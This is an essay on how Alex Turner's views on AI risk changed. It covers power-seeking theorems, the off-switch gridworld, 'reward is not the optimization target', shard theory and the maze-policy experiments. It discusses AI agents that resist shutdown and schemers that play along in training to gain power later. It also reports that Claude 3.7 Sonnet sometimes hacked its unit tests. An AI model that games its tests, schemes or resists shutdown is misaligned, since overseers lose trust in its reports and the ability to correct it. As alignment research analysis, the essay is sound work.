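# Alex Turner (TurnTrout): how his views on AI risk changed from 2019 onward

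## What did Turner's early work on side effects and power-seeking show?

Alexander Matt Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, is an AI safety researcher best known for theorems linking optimal behaviour with power-seeking. He proved them as a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, where he finished in 2022. He later rejected the focus on optimal behaviour.

Turner's early work belongs to the theory of reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and reward. An agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number called a reward. The reward function assigns these numbers to states or actions. The agent's policy determines what it does in each situation, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. A discount rate between 0 and 1, written γ, reduces the weight of later rewards. When γ is near 1, the distant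 future counts almost as much as the next step. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier history, and in the basic version the agent knows exactly which state it is in.

Turner applied these methods to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Until then, the claim had mostly been argued in prose, including a much-cited 2012 statement by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), retells an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine with no ill will towards anyone converts the whole Earth into computers to improve its odds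 of proving a conjecture. Sceptics replied that such stories project human drives onto software.

### Penalising side effects

Turner first worked on preventing AI systems from causing harmful side effects. A factory robot rewarded only for assembling widgets, for example, has no reason to avoid spilling paint. Its designers can correct the reward function afterward, but by then the robot may have broken something they cannot replace. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method for keeping an agent able to pursue many arbitrary goals. They expected that such an agent would usually remain able to pursue the right goal too, even though nobody has managed to specify it.

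The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For the i-th of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. AUP replaces the task reward R(s, a) with

R(s, a) − λ × [ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ] / [ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to earn each auxiliary reward, compared with doing nothing. The denominator removes the arbitrary scale of those rewards, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the test environments, reaching the goal ends the episode, so every auxiliary value falls to zero and the fraction equals 1. A goal worth 1 then yields a net reward of 1 − λ, which is negative if λ is above 1, so any λ above 1 is too high.

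Penalising gains in ability as well as losses discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, then disabling the switch raises the agent's ability to do almost anything, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small board-like environments with one trap each. The agent could push a crate permanently into a corner, bump into a pacing human, disable an off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to break, or block a pallet on its way to someone. An AUP agent that planned ahead got the best outcome in all five, compared with three for relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises losing access to states, and two for an ordinary reinforcement learner. A version of AUP that learned without a model of its environment failed the off-switch test, because the benefit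 of disabling the switch comes some steps later and a one-step comparison barely detects it. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used AUP's step-by-step comparison with inaction and its two-sided penalty, so the result is stronger evidence for those two design choices than for using random goals.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved from gridworlds with dozens of states, which are an easy test, to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. In SafeLife, patterns of cells live and die by simple rules, and an agent can wreck a pattern just by walking past it. The paper used a single auxiliary reward function, the output of a small network that had learned from random exploration to compress the agent's view into one number. On a task where new cells keep appearing at random, AUP earned 111% of the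 reward that the same training algorithm earned without the penalty, and caused 39% of the side effects. AUP did less well on other tasks. On one, it removed only a quarter of the side effects, and a crude penalty on any change from the starting position did much better. On another, it still caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward than the algorithm without the penalty.

By September 2021 Turner had become less enthusiastic about AUP as a safeguard for very capable systems. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, he predicted that competing firms would each raise the permitted impact a little further until one raised it too far. He also had no fully satisfactory solution to a problem case that the host, Daniel Filan, took from work by Victoria Krakovna. In this case, an agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will break a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. Because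 AUP compares each step with doing nothing from that point on, it treats closing the door as interference. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the penalty as a component, adapting it to arbitrary scoring functions.

### From side effects to power

The gridworld results didn't explain why protecting random goals should protect anything people care about. Turner told AXRP that he had only intuitions about this in 2019 (a dead agent can't achieve any goal, and a faster one gets better at most of them) and that he wrote his next paper to find a formal answer.

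Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which reached the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, written in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V* is the highest total discounted reward an agent could collect from state s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control its current state, and the factor in front keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. A junction from which the agent can settle in any of three lasting outcomes has POWER 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. By this definition, an action seeks power when it leads to states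 with more POWER than the alternative does.

An environment can contain both the dead end and the junction. One action leads to shutdown, and the other leads to the junction, where the agent can choose outcome A, B or C. All four endings are permanent, and the agent weighs the long run so heavily that only the ending it reaches matters. Four distinct rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to these endings in 24 ways. Shutdown is optimal only when it receives the largest reward, which happens in 6 of the 24 because the other three rewards can go in any order. In the remaining 18, the optimal policy avoids shutdown.

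Turner and colleagues use orbits to define "most reward functions" throughout their theorems. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions one can make by shuffling its numbers among the states. A tendency to favour one option holds for most reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour that option as favour the other. Each member counts equally, however likely a designer would be to write it down.

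Staying on wins the vote because of a symmetry in the environment. The junction's branch contains a copy of the shutdown branch, with A in place of shutdown, plus the additional outcomes B and C. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A produces one that makes staying on best. Each vote for shutdown is therefore matched by a different vote for staying on, so shutdown can never get more votes. The general proof makes the same swap with whole sets of possible futures. In *Alex Turner’s Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, an outside reader who spent a month on this research thought this reduction to symmetry made the result great.

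The proof needs different amounts of symmetry depending on how far ahead the agent looks. For results that hold at every discount rate, the larger set of options must contain a step-by-step copy of the smaller one, which is rare in realistic environments. If the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, only the states or loops it can end up in matter, so the larger set of those just has to contain a copy of the smaller. The paper's example is Pac-Man without its usual score. Walking into the ghost leads to a single game-over screen, while the other directions keep thousands of endings within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive for now.

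The action that gives an agent more power is still not always optimal. On AXRP, Turner imagined someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Using a turn to upgrade the teleporter would add a little power, but for nearly every destination it would waste a turn. The paper contains a similar formal case, in which the action that seeks more POWER has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal.

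"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" restricts its theorems to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes fully, and states that it does not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. It does conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Turner went much further in his thesis. He wrote that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction because most goals conflict with ours, and he gave about 70% odds that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field left its current path. He did not give his full argument for that number in the thesis, and none of his theorems implies it.

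### Dropping optimality

Nobody trains optimal agents for complicated tasks, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) looked for the property that the earlier proof relied on. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, they identified it as retargetability, which means that changing a decision-maker's parameters can redirect it to other outcomes.

Suppose a decision procedure has a parameter setting θ, such as a reward function, and chooses from a set of outcomes A or a set B with some probability. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if one fixed shuffle turns every θ that favours A into a θ that favours B. Then at least as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A. The 2022 paper also quantifies this tendency. If n different shuffles each meet this condition, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B. The shutdown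 example has three such shuffles, each swapping shutdown with one of the other endings, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

The result covers any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes (how much the agent's goal values them on average), so the agent does not have to maximise. It can settle for any plan above a threshold or pick an outcome at random. The result does not cover a procedure that chooses A whatever its settings. The parameters can also be rewards for what the agent observes, so the agent no longer needs to see the full state.

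Turner and Tadepalli analyzed Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game long known to be hard for learning algorithms. An agent that stays in the first room can end up with a key or with nothing. One that can explore three more rooms can also get a sword. If the reward for the key is higher, the better explorer may stay in the first room, but if the two rewards are swapped, it leaves for the sword. DQN, an older algorithm, never finds its way out of the first room, so no choice of item rewards can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli predicted from this that better training methods would be more retargetable, and argued that the agents of 2022 failed to resist shutdown because they could not find plans for doing so.

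Many of the earlier conditions still apply. The option that needs power must open up more outcomes, the shuffled settings must be ones the training process could receive, and each setting counts equally. The tendency to seek power arises only from retargetability over final outcomes, since retargetability over the next button press has little to do with survival. For trained systems, Turner and his coauthor speculated, without proof, that different reward functions would instil different internal goals.

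### Objections and replies

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had criticized the focus on optimality early on in an online exchange with Turner. He argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and take infinite computation to find, which makes it more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Ngo accepted simplified models in general, but he thought this one described a different phenomenon from intelligence that looks similar in tiny examples, and that studying it could make people worse at reasoning about real agents. He also argued that a neural network trained from scratch on a random reward function would probably get stuck long before it formed anything like a goal, and that the goals networks do learn might look nothing like a sample of reward functions.

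Turner replied at the time that optimal behaviour was the easier case and should be understood first, before adding complications. He also argued that the reasoning extended to real agents. People can already see that most goals go better if the agent stays on, so an agent smarter than people would see it too, even if it was far from optimal. He agreed that the biases of the training method would affect the resulting policy. The argument about staying on works for an agent that already plans towards goals, but Ngo's doubts included whether training produces such agents. Turner later conceded that Ngo had been right about optimal policies. Retargetability removes the need to assume infinite computation, but it does not answer Ngo's point about learned goals.

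Even without the assumption of optimality, the theorems cover many reward functions, while a developer who trains an agent has picked one. Someone who knows that shutdown received the 4 learns nothing from the 18 assignments in which it didn't. The count of 18 in 24 becomes a 75% chance only if every assignment is equally likely, and designers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021, but replied that designers who try to specify a good reward function may still find it hard to hit one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about designers, and the theorems provide no evidence for it.

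The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against reading the theorems as evidence of catastrophe. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he objected, among other things, that they assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, and that they model agents intelligent enough to overpower humanity but too unsophisticated to understand why they shouldn't. He reworked the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), so the two papers are not independent criticisms.

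The later paper separates three claims that Bostrom's formulation combines or omits: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he has other values. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, whereas Turner's theorems mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown explains why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but it gives little reason to expect that an agent would try.

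Thorstad then applies the same counting to a modified example. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. In the worked example, using ten such states instead of one would make Dreamland optimal for 10 in every 13 assignments of distinct rewards. Either the danger is easy to fix, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case we can infer little from the number of states about behaviour in the original case either. This seems a sound objection to using the count to forecast behaviour. It doesn't refute the theorem, which does not imply that a modeller's division of states will match what an agent values.

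Thorstad's last objection is that shuffled versions of an agent's values matter only if training could easily have produced them. An agent that values shutdown above all else acts on the values it has, and the shuffled versions don't influence it. Thorstad thinks it implausible that training could easily have given such different values to a superintelligent agent with a fair capacity for moral learning. In the same way, a decent person who meets an old lady at a crossing isn't just lucky to prefer helping her to robbing her, however many crimes are available. Turner had already written a reply of sorts in his thesis, that an AI may know perfectly well what people want and still not do it. Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation differ, but answers that somebody has to argue that the motivation would be missing.

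A 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which builds on Turner's model, narrows this gap. They hold fixed what the agent learned in training and shuffle only the rewards for situations it has not met. The theorem still weights every arrangement of those rewards equally, although a real network and its training method would favour some over others.

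## Why did he reject reward maximisation, the inner/outer split and counting arguments?

From 2022, Turner's main question was how training determines the goals a real network ends up with. He already had doubts about maximisation before then. In the September 2021 AXRP interview, when he was still extending the power-seeking theorems, he called objective maximisation "an unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties people want from a powerful AI. A maximiser picks whichever achievable outcome scores best, and Turner, drawing on the theorems, thought that outcome would be catastrophic for all but very few objectives. He also doubted that maximisation describes people, except in the trivial sense that any behaviour maximises an objective worth 1 if history goes exactly as it went and 0 otherwise.

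At that point he still assumed that an agent would pursue the objective its designers gave it. He dropped this assumption in 2022.

### What reward does in training

Turner set out his new view in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), an essay that grew out of conversations with Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher. He argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimisers, meaning agents that reliably prefer getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but the agent need not come to want the reward itself.

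His point is easiest to see in a simple training method. In REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward R, and then changes its parameters θ by

Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The learning rate α sets the general step size, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. Suppose a simple agent keeps one score for each of two actions, converts the scores to probabilities with the standard softmax function, and starts out equally likely to take either action. If α × (R − b) is 1, a single update raises the chance of the chosen action from 50% to about 73%. If it is 2, the chance rises to about 88%. Reward therefore scales the size of each update. The formula does not include the reward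 that the other action would have earned.

In Turner's main example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is presumably processing trash, cans and arm movements at the time, so the update strengthens something like "if there is trash in view, grab it". Once the robot understands that the button causes these updates, it could seize the button. Turner questions why it would, since training has strengthened its decisions about trash and it has never made a decision for the sake of an update. It could also foresee that rewarding itself for pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor, which is bad by its current values. If the robot might press the button by accident early on, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what the button does.

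The robot's reason for leaving the button alone is a case of instrumental convergence, because agents with almost any goal have reason to protect that goal. Pope noticed that, for the same reason, the robot might still take control of the button so that nobody else could change its values. People would then have lost control of the robot even though it was not seeking reward.

Turner rejects the common objection that training keeps whatever earns high reward and so must select for agents that care about reward. He argues that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that mainly want genetic fitness. He also gives the example of an agent that earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, where the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal, or for reaching red things, as for seeking reward.

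Researchers have also proved that some algorithms eventually arrive at an optimal policy. Turner discusses value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for every state. In each round, the algorithm recomputes each state's estimate from that state's reward and the discounted estimates of the states it can lead to. If a drug on the far side of the world would be enormously rewarding, its value spreads backward through the table until it reaches the agent's current state, and the agent sets off to take the drug. A real learner never completes such a table, because it would have to know what every action does or try it, and an AI that tried everything once would soon destroy itself. Richard Ngo had made a related point in his exchange with Turner, that the proofs cover lookup tables and almost none of them carry over to neural networks.

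So the theorems describe where certain algorithms end up under conditions that real training doesn't meet. They cannot rule out that a real agent comes to seek reward in some other way, and Turner accepted that this could happen. He thought some people care about reward for its own sake, though usually less than they care about other things. In 2023 he also limited the essay's claims to methods like REINFORCE, in which the agent learns a policy directly and does not plan with a model of its environment.

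### Do trained systems seek reward anyway?

Planning systems are the hardest case for Turner. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, searches through possible continuations before it moves. One critic argued that such a system does optimise reward, because with enough search it finds the true result of every line of play and the errors in its learned estimates no longer matter. Such programs will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if that makes the win safer, as one would expect if only the reward for winning counted. Turner replied that the search relies on the network's learned estimates of how good a position is, so in his view the whole system pursues something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning.

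The two descriptions barely differ in a board game, but they diverge in open-ended work. Another commenter imagined an advanced AI with a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope. Nobody could write a reward function that scores such an idea, so the AI would have to judge it by learned estimates. In a world too large to explore, these estimates might never match the true reward. The critic seems right about games with fixed rules and a perfect simulator, and Turner's claim is stronger outside them.

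The same dispute affects Turner's attack on Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* called reinforcement learning unpromising because it typically creates systems that seek to maximise reward. Turner called this nonsense and pointed out that reinforcement learning from human ratings had become the best available tool for aligning language models. But Bostrom was writing about programs that learn to predict future reward, such as those that play backgammon, and expected trouble once such a program understood the world well enough to find other ways of getting reward. The success of chatbots trained on human ratings doesn't show that Bostrom was wrong about those programs.

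Turner also blamed the vocabulary. In *The danger of suggestive terminology* he lists words that he thinks suggest unproven conclusions, among them "reward", "optimal" and even "power-seeking". In the discussion under *Dreams of AI alignment: The danger of suggestive names*, he objected that the researcher Ajeya Cotra leans on "reward" in her argument that ordinary training could end in an AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, answered that the argument would stand if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Greenblatt also had doubts about the argument, because he thought that training a second copy of the model to flag bad actions might be enough to block that particular route to takeover. His substitution shows that the argument doesn't depend on the pleasant associations of "reward". It does still depend on an AI generalising from its training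 to pursuing reinforcement itself, which Turner disputes.

One reviewer who praised the essay agreed that nobody should assume models seek reward by definition, but said a fair first guess is still that a trained model will get high reward. He later withdrew the review, then restored it, clarifying that he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely. He gave the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2025, which sometimes hacked the unit tests meant to check its code.

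A model that rigs a test is, by Turner's definition, choosing reward without the finished task, so this behaviour counts against him if it is reliable. The cause is less clear. If training rewarded rigged tests, the model may simply have learned a habit, much as an OpenAI boat-racing agent had years earlier learned to circle for points. Turner distinguishes this from an AI that works out for itself that it should pursue its reward signal. Checking whether a model exploits kinds of loophole that were never rewarded in training could help tell the two apart. Either cause is a problem for a developer who wants working code. Turner's advice about the button is also hard to follow in programming tasks, where the model can often access the tests.

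Turner had argued that early in training, an agent would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In a note added to the essay in 2025, he wrote that he had not understood what pretraining changes. A language model has already learned from a great deal of text before reinforcement learning starts, so it can think about rewards and graders from the beginning, and training may well reinforce those thoughts. He now treats the matter as an empirical question. This concession matters because the trash robot's indifference to its button depended on its never having acted on such a thought.

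### The inner/outer split

Alignment researchers often distinguish outer alignment, which means specifying the right training objective, from inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to pursue that objective. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner argues against a plan that follows this division. Developers would capture what people want in a loss function (the score that training is meant to lower), train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimising it.

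Turner thinks that writing a score that is safe to maximise may be harder than the entire alignment problem. If a very intelligent agent searches for the plan that scores best, the score has to be right about every plan the agent could think of, including plans that score well only because they fool the scorer. He also thinks nobody needs such a score, because a loss function is a tool for shaping the network. A parent can teach a child honesty with praise and occasional scolding, without a formula for honesty that would survive a genius looking for loopholes. Turner considers it unnecessary, very hard and unnatural to make an AI care only about the score. He would replace both halves of the inner/outer split with the single question of how to grow good cognition inside the trained agent.

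A case from another researcher's work on brain-like AI supports Turner's objection to the inner/outer split. Suppose an update makes the AI look more favourably on hacking its own reward system. The AI's expectations now match the reward it would actually get, so its inner alignment has improved by the usual definition, yet nobody would want that update. The researcher still considered the split an excellent starting point, as long as nobody expects a separate solution for each half.

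The best defence of the inner/outer split is probably that it separates two kinds of mistake. Developers can reinforce the wrong behaviour, for instance when human raters reward flattery. They can also reinforce the right behaviour and get a model that learned it for the wrong reasons. These mistakes need different checks, and a developer who follows Turner's advice could still make either of them. His objections are strong against the plan of perfecting an objective and then building something that maximises it, but weaker against using "inner" and "outer" to describe what went wrong.

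### Counting arguments

A model that behaves well for the wrong reasons is especially worrying if it does so on purpose. Researchers use the word "scheming" for an AI that plays along in training so that it can gain power and pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on the subject, laid out a counting argument for expecting it:

1. To earn high reward without scheming, a model needs fairly specific goals.
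2. A schemer can earn high reward with a wide range of goals, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to play along.
3. So there are more possible schemers that earn high reward than possible non-schemers that do.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to select a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. A network that handles new data correctly must compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training examples can do anything on other inputs. Vastly more functions memorise than generalise, so by this reasoning training should produce one that memorises.

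They work this out for adding numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A network trained on 992 of the pairs could fit them perfectly and still give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the others, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions fit the training data. The share of these functions that gets even half of the unseen sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet real networks trained on those 992 pairs do generalise.

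Turner had read a draft of that essay and built on it in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), a memo he first wrote for a retreat. He concluded that the counting argument provides roughly zero evidence that scaling up language models, with light training on human ratings, will produce schemers, but he did not rule out scheming. He thought a repaired argument would have to measure how much of the network's parameter space leads to scheming, because many parameter settings can compute the same function and some functions take up far more of that space than others.

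Defenders of counting replied that this was what they had meant all along. As one commenter on the memo pointed out, the people best known for such arguments, Evan Hubinger among them, do not endorse counting functions, though the commenter allowed that others might have reasoned that way by mistake. Their version weights each possibility by the network's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The chance of getting a schemer is then

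(total weight of the schemers that fit the training data) / (total weight of all the models that fit it)

Suppose 90 schemers and 10 non-schemers fit the training data. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of getting a schemer is 90%. If each non-schemer is 21 times as likely as each schemer, the total weights are 90 for schemers and 210 for non-schemers, and the chance falls to 30%. If each schemer is more likely than each non-schemer, the chance rises above 90%, approaching 100% as the difference grows.

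The formula is sound, but someone has to supply the weights, and Turner noted that Hubinger himself agreed that nobody understands the parameter space well enough to do so. Hubinger had also appealed to the Solomonoff prior, an idealised rule that gives shorter computer programs more weight. Turner thought this was even weaker than counting functions, since functions at least have something to do with neural networks. In a later comment he repeated that a counting argument is invalid without a discussion of "the neural net prior". When someone suggested that most programs able to build a mind-uploading device would also kill everyone, Turner replied that, whether or not this was true, one cannot ignore how people arrive at a program.

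A more modest defence treats the count as a starting point for someone who knows little else. If all you know about Bob's dinner is that most restaurants in town are Chinese, you should think there's a good chance he ate Chinese food, even though this method will sometimes mislead you. But we know more than that about neural networks, because the addition example shows that they strongly favour functions that generalise. It doesn't show which goals they favour, since a schemer that does its work well has also generalised. Belrose and Pope's example therefore refutes the unweighted count but doesn't establish how likely scheming is.

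The memo is also limited in scope, because Turner excluded cases in which developers deliberately train an AI to act autonomously. Another commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* asked about models that reason at length and train for a very long time on tasks that reward results, until they become agents that pursue outcomes in many settings. The commenter thought that many people who worry about scheming had such training in mind. Developers now train their leading models in much this way, so even if Turner were entirely right about lightly trained language models, we could conclude little about today's agents.

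### Turning the objection on his own theorems

Turner's own theorems also rely on counting. In a footnote to the memo, he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because of his two papers on power-seeking. Turner and colleagues counted every shuffled reward function equally, so anyone who bases a forecast on their theorems has to assume that designers are about equally likely to choose any of these functions and that the trained agent will pursue the one it received. The objection to unweighted counts undermines the first assumption, and the 2022 essay undermines the second.

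He had seen part of the difficulty before he changed his mind. In an earlier post on realistic objectives, he observed that programmers reward a few visible features, such as the dots eaten in Pac-Man, and that most ways of shuffling such a reward are absurd, so he tried counting by features. In one small environment, going left leads only to a triangle, while going right gives access to a circle or a star. If the reward depends only on shape, going right is best for at least two thirds of the ways to shuffle values among the shapes. Counting over individual states had guaranteed only half.

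In another environment, the reward depends on the agent's two coordinates, both of which are lower on the left. Swapping the weights on the coordinates never changes which direction is optimal for the agent, so the theorem gives no guarantee here. The strength of the result depends on which reward functions one counts. Turner believed at the time that realistic reward functions were varied enough for the theorems to apply where it mattered.

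He has since added a warning to the top of both that post and his original explanation of the theorems, saying that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception that "can seriously damage your ability to understand how AI works". He thinks the 2021 paper makes this mistake "super strongly" and its 2022 sequel, on retargetability, less badly. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and in the memo he blamed the idea of reward-maximising AI for thousands of hours he had misdirected into proving theorems about power-seeking. He added disclaimers to the 2021 paper but did not retract it, and wrote, "I still like the first paper, am proud of it".

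In his concession to Ngo, Turner added that the theorems are still informative in an interesting way about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan. Using them to predict behaviour would then require knowing how readily training produces each such goal, and neither paper provides that information.

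## What research did he take up instead?

In 2022, Turner began studying how training shapes a learner. He then examined the internals of trained networks, and later tried to change what networks learn during training. None of this work depends on how an ideal optimiser would behave.

### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope started with people, the only general intelligences known to have developed human values. They argued that genes can't directly encode a fear of death, because each brain forms its own concept of death as it learns, and the genome can't specify where in the brain that concept will end up. Genes can supply simple reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar, and a general method of learning. On this view, most of a person's values develop from those two things over a lifetime.

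They called the result shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke.

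Udell (2022) gives a longer example in *Shard Theory*. A baby moves more or less at random until a lollipop lands on its tongue. The sugar sets off a reward circuit, and the brain strengthens whatever it was computing in, say, the last 30 seconds. Reaching for the red lollipop in front of it leads to sugar again, so that habit grows stronger each time, while random twitching doesn't reliably lead to sugar and gains little. Crying sometimes brings a lollipop within reach, so the habits of crying and reaching become linked. The child ends up with something like a desire for lollipops, which is strong when one is in view. As with Turner's trash robot, the desire is for the object, not the reward.

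An adult has many shards, and several may influence the same decision. Turner and Pope describe them as bidding for plans, with a juice shard favouring plans that lead to juice. They expect something similar in artificial networks. Daniel Filan introduced the theory on AXRP in 2023 as a perspective on what AI training and human learning have in common. If Turner and Pope are right, a trained network should have several goals that are active in different situations, and its training history should help predict what those goals are.

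Most people who know that heroin would flood their reward circuits still avoid it, which is not what one might expect of reward maximisers. Udell's explanation, like Turner's for the robot that leaves its button alone, is that people's present values would fare badly once a heroin shard had formed. But a reward maximiser might avoid heroin too, since addiction could reduce total reward over a lifetime, so the example is weaker than it looks. Udell's other example is a student who turns down a top law school because it would feed an egotism the student already dislikes. The student avoids the egotism precisely because it would bring plenty of reward.

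Under shard theory, even partial success in alignment has some value. Udell hoped that if a network had some human-friendly shards among many alien ones, the friendly shards would still bargain for part of what people care about. This would require them to survive once the AI is clever enough to examine its own values, and critics doubted that they would.

Turner had sketched a way to train an AI to care about diamonds by giving it that value before it understands its training. One critic replied that the AI would also pick up many related values, such as a liking for glittering things, and that how it later resolved conflicts among them would depend on details nobody controls. For example, people who enjoy mocking their opponents but feel slightly uneasy about it might resolve that conflict either way, and the stronger feeling might not win. Turner agreed that this process of reflection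 was sensitive in some ways. But he argued that an AI that cares about diamonds has a reason to protect that value while it reflects, because losing it would mean fewer diamonds. He also pointed out that he had never aimed for an AI that cares only about diamonds. His answer works if the AI's diamond value still has a good deal of influence when reflection begins, which is much of what the critic was disputing.

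The theory is also vague. It has no mathematics, and even a sympathetic reader asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether a neuron can move from one to another. Turner insisted that the theory rules things out, and that you can't explain just any behaviour by saying that a shard caused it. But testing such an explanation requires knowing what the agent's training rewarded and when, which nobody knows in detail for a human being. Other readers objected that genes clearly shape people's values, since twin studies find that political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner answered that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, although evolution is unlikely to have built mathematics into the brain. Genes can affect how a brain region learns without fixing what it learns.

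Another critic thought most of the theory's true claims were already present, under other names, in work on predictive processing (a theory of the brain as a prediction machine) and on minds made of several agents. That objection is more about who deserves credit than about whether the claims are true. Udell wrote that the theory was "probably not going to pan out", but thought its rivals had little support either. Turner later explained that he got stuck before he had written much beyond the introductory material. More theory also seemed less important to him when he hadn't yet confirmed some of his basic suspicions in real systems.

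### The maze experiments

A trained network makes a better test than a person because its history is known. Turner proposed and supervised *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study of a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

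Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner forked at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. One of those was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after the team allowed for the number of steps. An agent that weighed the cheese against the length of the walk would ignore the straight-line distance, because it can't go through walls. The cheese seems to attract the network more when it is closer in a straight line, even if the walk is just as long.

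They then searched for the goal inside the network. At a layer about halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 channels, the position of the high numbers moved with the cheese. To check whether the network uses these channels, the team replaced their values with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

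Next they set one number in one of those channels to 5.5, out of 32,768 at that layer, and the network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. Over all reachable squares in 13 × 13 mazes, this edit averaged 0.647 on a measure of how likely the network is to take each step towards the chosen square. Editing all 11 channels raised the average to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so information about its location must also be held in other parts of the network that the team did not find. Squares far from the usual route to the top right were hard to reach with any of these edits.

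The team also ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the network ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner worked only when added.

These results fit shard theory fairly well. The network has at least two goals, the situation affects which one it pursues, and both goals come from things that accompanied reward in training. Still, the cheese and the corner coincided throughout training, and researchers already knew that this network could confuse them. The theory's larger claims are about shards that bargain or reflect, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to those.

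### Steering vectors

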